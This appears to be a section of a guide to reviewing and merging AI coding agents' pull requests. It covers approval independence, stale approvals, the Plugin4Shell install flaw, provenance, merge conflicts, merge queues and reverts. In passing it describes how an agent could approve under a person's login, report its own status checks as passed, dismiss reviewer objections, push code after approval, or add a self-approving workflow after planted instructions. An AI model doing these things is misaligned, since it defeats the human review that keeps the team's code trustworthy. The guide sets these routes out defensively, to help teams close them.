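Copilot shouldn't be left to approve changes to AGENTS.md, even though it is documentation, because agents act on it. Leaving tests to Copilot is also risky, since a weakened test can let a fault through in the next change. It would be safer to start with a few folders that neither agents nor CI act on, such as those holding the text of the help pages, and to add others only after somebody has checked a sample of Copilot's approvals.

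## Merging: who approves, what is approved and how it is undone

An approval, whether from a person or from Copilot, protects the main branch only if the approver is independent of whoever made the change. The code that enters the main branch must also be the code that was approved, and it must work with everything else the team has merged in the meantime.

### Who counts as an independent approver

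Required approvals on GitHub must come from people with write access or from a file's named owner, and nobody can approve their own pull request. Copilot cloud agent has its own account, so the developer who gave it the task is not formally the author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval still doesn't count towards the required number. If it did, the record would show an author and a separate reviewer although only one person was involved.

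This rule works only if GitHub can identify which work is the agent's. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code by six coding agents. Copilot, Devin and Jules opened their pull requests from bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code used the account of the person operating them. That same person merged 81% of the merged Codex fixes, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. For Copilot, Devin and Jules, an account other than the bot's merged every fix for which GitHub recorded who merged it.

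Operators were also quick to merge. Of the 306 fixes they merged themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comments. The owner of one audio library merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to let the software reuse a stored calculation, but it never recorded which audio the calculation belonged to, so the software usually still repeated the calculation.

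Requiring an approval would stop an operator from merging alone, but an agent that shares a person's account can give an approval in that person's name. Suppose the bookshop's developer runs Claude Code with their own GitHub login. The agent can approve a colleague's pull request, and GitHub will count that as the developer's approval. If the colleague's agent wrote the pull request, one agent has written the change and another has approved it, under the names of two people who may not have read it.

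In the repository of crewAI, a project for building agents, AI agents already post reviews as comments from a maintainer's account. Of 283 agent pull requests, 220 had such a comment, beginning "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". The comments did not approve the pull requests. If an agent left out that opening sentence, it would be hard to distinguish from the maintainer.

Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people in five repositories, using pull requests from the first half of 2025. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin.

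| | Agent pull requests (1,059) | Human pull requests (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that somebody other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merge rate with such an approval | 95% | 96% |
| Merge rate without one | 12% | 61% |

Once somebody else had approved a change, it made no difference whether an agent or a person had written it. The gap comes from unapproved changes, because people often merge their own. Of the unapproved human-written changes that were merged, 88% were merged by their author. An agent working under a person's account could presumably merge its own changes too, which seems a good reason to give agents their own accounts.

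### Two trusted people, and ways round them

SLSA's *Source*, part of a set of security standards for the software supply chain, defines independence more strictly. At its highest level, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. It defines a trusted person as a human, so on a strict reading an agent's pull request needs two human reviewers. A GitHub team that requires one approval meets this requirement for a Copilot change only if the person who invoked Copilot has also read the change and agreed to it, which GitHub doesn't check.

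SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot, such as Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes package updates. The exemption applies only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this condition poorly, because a stranger who can't change its code can still change what it does by writing a line in a bug report, which has much the same effect.

Automation can also approve pull requests, because a GitHub setting lets Actions workflows do so. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, rates this setting as high severity and describes it as part of the default configuration. An attacker could add a workflow that approves their own pull request, then merge the pull request. An agent that can push workflow files could do the same after reading planted instructions, so a team should turn the setting off unless it has a specific need for it.

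Write access gives an agent two less obvious ways around the merge requirements. GitHub lets any person or program with write access set the result of any status check, so an agent could in principle report that its tests had passed. A team can prevent this by naming the one app whose result counts. If a reviewer has asked for changes and isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. A team can restrict that right to particular people, though the restriction does little if one of them lets an agent use their login.

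### Approving one version and merging another

Suppose the bookshop's reviewer approves the parser fix. Five minutes later, the agent responds to a late comment by pushing another commit, which changes the date order in the settings file to month first. If the approval still stands, the developer can merge a line that no reviewer has seen. Human authors can also push commits after approval, but an agent can answer a comment within minutes, and GitHub can merge a pull request automatically as soon as it meets the requirements.

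OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes a just-in-time attack, in which somebody deliberately adds dangerous code after approval, right before the merge. GitHub has an optional setting to guard against this. GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves it and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes.

A looser option keeps older approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub calls this a compromise for pull requests that need many reviews. It recommends dismissing stale approvals if the team is worried about someone adding content to an approved pull request, a worry that seems justified with coding agents.

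An approval can attach to a commit or to a diff, and the two rules give different results. A commit rule allows the merge only if

hash(branch now) = hash(branch when approved).

This is strict because the hash covers every file and the whole history. Bringing the branch up to date with the main branch gives it a new latest commit, so the approval lapses even if the proposed lines are the same. A diff rule compares only the proposal:

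diff(base now, branch now) = diff(base when approved, branch when approved).

Here the base is the last commit that the branch shares with the main branch. Under the diff rule, reviewers don't have to approve the same lines repeatedly, but the rest of the program may have changed since they approved them.

GitHub mostly ties an approval to the diff. Since *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), if a team has turned on dismissal of approvals, a change of base that introduces new changes after a review also cancels the approval. The same update stopped GitHub from combining approvals across pull requests, which had allowed merges into a protected branch without an approved pull request. SLSA also ties an approval to one repository and branch, so code approved for an experimental branch needs another review before it enters the main one.

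### Plugin4Shell: asking for a commit and checking what arrived

Binding an approval to a hash protects people only if a program checks the files against that hash. A flaw in four coding agents shows what can happen without this check. The marketplaces that supply plugins for these agents guard against tampering by pinning each plugin to the hash of one reviewed commit. In September 2026, the company Air Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install something other than the reviewed commit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell*.

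The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked what they had received. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could deliver different code without the victim clicking on anything, and the agent would report that it had installed the reviewed version.

The repair is one comparison. After fetching the files, the agent works out which commit it actually has and stops unless

hash(files received) = hash(commit reviewed).

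Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

Even an excellent review is wasted if a later step requests a commit by its hash and doesn't check what it receives. For example, the bookshop's release script might fetch "the approved commit" and build whatever comes back. Before building, the script should compute the hash of its copy and check that it matches the approved one. This takes a fraction of a second because Git already names commits by their content.

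### Proving that a team followed its rules

A customer who receives the bookshop's software can't see whether anybody approved the change to the date order. Even the developers may not know whether an administrator switched the rules off one evening. SLSA addresses this with provenance, a signed record of how a version came to exist, which the hosting platform produces when the branch changes. The standard has four levels:

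1. The team uses version control.
2. The platform preserves the branch's history and issues provenance for each new version.
3. The platform enforces the team's stated rules continuously.
4. Two trusted people review every change to a protected branch.

The continuity requirement covers administrators, who can turn rules off. If someone turns a rule off, adds a commit and turns the rule back on, the team can claim to have enforced the rule only from the next protected version onwards.

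The platform still keeps the record of its own actions. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, point out that a compromised platform could accept a forbidden change and delete or reorder the entries that would reveal it. Their system, gittuf, moves the evidence into the repository. Everyone who pushes adds a signed entry to a shared log, which also records review approvals and changes to the rules. Any developer with a copy can check the log against the rules and detect missing or reordered entries. A team can also require several people to sign a change to the rules, so one stolen administrator login is not enough to change them.

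In tests on large repositories such as those of Git and Kubernetes, gittuf increased storage by less than 4% and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each push. It moved up to OpenSSF's incubating stage in June 2025, according to the foundation's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025).

gittuf identifies people by their signing keys, so it is no better than SLSA at telling who was at the keyboard. If the agent on the developer's laptop can use the developer's key, it can sign an approval, and every colleague who checks the log will find it valid. Provenance can prove that two keys approved an exact version, but not that two people read it.

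### Two good branches that fail together

Suppose the bookshop's main branch has a function called parse_date, which the orders page uses. Two agents start from the same commit.

- The first agent renames the function read_date and updates the orders page to match. All tests pass on its branch.
- The second agent adds an invoices page that calls parse_date. All tests pass on its branch too, because the function still has its old name there.

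Reviewers correctly approve both changes. The team merges the rename and then the invoices page, and Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different files. The main branch now has a page that calls an undefined function, so the build fails. In a language that looks up names only when the program runs, the build might succeed, and the error would appear only when someone first opened an invoice.

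*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) separates three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, Git can't combine the edits. In a build conflict, Git combines them but the result doesn't compile, as with the renamed function. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles but does the wrong thing. For example, if one agent changes prices from pounds to pence while another adds a £4 delivery charge, still in pounds, the shop will charge customers 4 pence for delivery.

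Git's ordinary merge compares lines, so it can also report a conflict between compatible changes. *MergirafSemi* (2026) gives the example of two developers who each add an unrelated function at the same place in a file. Tools that compare the structure of the program avoid some of these false conflicts, but they still can't determine whether a price is in pounds or pence.

Giving each agent its own files doesn't prevent these problems, as the renamed function shows. It doesn't even prevent textual conflicts. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) tried merging 715 pairs of agent pull requests that had been open at the same time. Git reported conflicts in 167 pairs, and in 79 of those (47%) the two pull requests changed none of the same files.

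Branches that start at different times explain most of this. Suppose one agent branches off on Monday and edits the parser. On Tuesday a colleague merges a different edit to the same lines. On Wednesday a second agent branches off and edits only the invoices page. Its pull request lists one file, but its branch also contains Tuesday's parser. Git compares both branches with Monday's code, the last version they share, and finds two conflicting edits to the parser. Monday's branch would have conflicted with the main branch even without the second agent. Subramanian and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their 79 pairs were like that. They also chose the sample to include many pairs from different agents, so 47% is not a general rate.

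The number of possible clashes grows quickly. With k open pull requests there are

k(k − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, or 276 for 24 pull requests. The textual check itself is cheap, at a median of 0.02 seconds per pair, so Subramanian and colleagues advise running it on every pair where that is possible. Building and testing every pair would cost far more.

### Merge queues

The simplest protection against a build conflict is to update each branch from the main branch and test it again before merging. GitHub calls this a strict check and makes it the default when a team requires status checks. After the rename is merged, the invoices branch has to include the updated main branch, and its tests fail before it can be merged.

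This becomes expensive on a busy project because each merge puts every other branch out of date. If ten pull requests are ready and all the remaining ones update and retest after each merge, the team runs

10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55

rounds of tests to merge ten changes. An update that alters a diff can also cancel its approval, so a strict team may have to ask its reviewers again as well.

A merge queue does the updating automatically. Once a pull request has its approvals and has passed its checks, somebody with write access adds it to the queue. GitHub then tests it on top of the latest main branch together with everything ahead of it. If the rename is ahead of the invoices page, the queue tests

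1. main branch + rename
2. main branch + rename + invoices page.

The rename passes and is merged. The invoices page fails, so it isn't merged and the main branch keeps working. The agent can then change one word and try again.

A merge queue catches only the problems its tests exercise. If no test opens an invoice or adds a delivery charge, a broken combination of changes can be merged without any reviewer having seen the changes together. Tests of how the parts of a program work together therefore matter more when many agents work at once.

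### Experiments with several agents

Merge conflicts are routine in systems that split one large task among several agents. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), a manager agent divided the work among "engineer" agents, each in its own worktree. An engineer whose branch conflicted with the main branch had to resolve the conflict and resubmit.

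Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, doubted that separate worktrees were the right approach. Their system, STORM, puts all the engineers in one folder and checks every write. An agent may change a file only if, for every file g that it has read,

version of g when the agent read it = version of g now.

This is close to the rule Sun and colleagues used in 2005 to decide whether an isolated program could commit, except that STORM applies it at each write instead of once at the end. An agent that fails the check receives the current text and tries again while still working on the problem.

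Both teams used Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python libraries in which agents write missing code until the libraries' own tests pass. Both also tried putting the agents in one shared folder and simply telling them to stay out of each other's files. The table shows the average share of tests passed. Every setup with more than one agent had four engineer agents.

| Set-up | Geng and Neubig, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Liu and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
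|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| Shared folder, separated by instructions | 56.1% | 65.4% |
| Separate worktrees | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| STORM | Not tested | 82.5% |

Geng and Neubig found worktrees three points better than instructions alone, while Liu and colleagues found the two about equal. With only 16 libraries, differences of this size could easily be chance. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, Geng and Neubig found a larger advantage for worktrees (63.3% against 55.5%), perhaps because those tasks don't come already divided into files.

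STORM's lead is too large to dismiss in the same way. Liu and colleagues attribute it to when conflicts were discovered. With worktrees, most conflicts surfaced only after an agent had committed its work or at the merge, and runs with late conflicts had lower final pass rates. On the libraries whose files depended most on one another, worktrees scored 36.3% and STORM 70.9%. Late discovery may not be the whole cause, since difficult libraries probably produce both more conflicts and more failures. The researchers also measured conflicts only indirectly, from the manager's reviews.

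Adding engineers didn't reliably improve results. Geng and Neubig's system did worse on Commit0-Lite with eight engineers than with four, while STORM improved from 71.3% with a maximum of two to 87.1% with a maximum of eight.

These experiments measured finished work, not safety. When agents share a folder, nobody can discard one agent's branch and leave the others untouched, and a hijacked agent could edit a file that the other agents are about to read. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which agents keep their worktrees but declare what they intend to change before they start. A control program can then reject incompatible plans before the agents have worked on them for hours. This depends on the agents describing their plans accurately, and they must ask permission again for any unplanned edit.

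### What a revert restores

Some faults still get merged. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 14 changed what the software did in some case that the description didn't mention. One made a search miss certain entries, and the project later corrected it with another change. The alternative is to revert the faulty change with a new commit that restores the lines it removed and deletes the lines it added. Git keeps both commits in the history.

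Suppose the bookshop merges the month-first setting on a Monday along with several other agent changes, and notices on Thursday.

| What the merge brought in | What the revert does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The month-first setting | Restores day first in the files | The shop's server runs the faulty version until the next release |
| Three days of orders with wrong dates | Nothing | Someone has to correct the records |
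| A database change that merged two columns into one | Restores the code that expects two columns | The database still has one, so the old code may fail |
| A password in a committed file | Removes it from the newest version | The old commit and every copy of it still contain the password |
| A sentence in AGENTS.md | Removes the sentence | Agents have worked under it for three days |

The wrong dates can be hard to correct. If the software stored only its own reading of each date, the shop has to work out the true date from another record, such as the payment record. Customers may also have received reminders or cancellations based on the wrong date, which the shop cannot undo and can only compensate for.

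Cancelling the password is the safe response. Deleting it from the history is disruptive because every later commit gets a new name. SLSA permits such deletion only for legal or privacy reasons and recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person authorise it. It also warns that the content may survive in backups and on developers' machines.

Later work that depends on the reverted change causes the most trouble on a busy project. If another agent has written a page that uses a function from that change, the revert breaks the page, and Git may report no conflict, as with the renamed function. A revert therefore needs the same tests as any other change. On a protected branch it also needs an approval, which somebody facing an angry shopkeeper may be tempted to bypass with administrator rights.

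If the agent corrects the setting on its old branch and the team merges that branch again, the merge does not restore the parser fix, which the revert also removed. Git treats the branch's earlier commits as already merged, and it again reports no conflict. The team has to revert the revert before merging again or have the agent redo the work on a new branch.

GitHub lets a team require a linear history, which it says can make reverting easier. One way to comply is a squash merge, which turns a pull request into a single commit that one revert can undo. This is convenient when everything in the pull request was bad, but at the bookshop the revert would also remove the parser fix and its test. That is one more reason to keep unrelated changes in separate pull requests.
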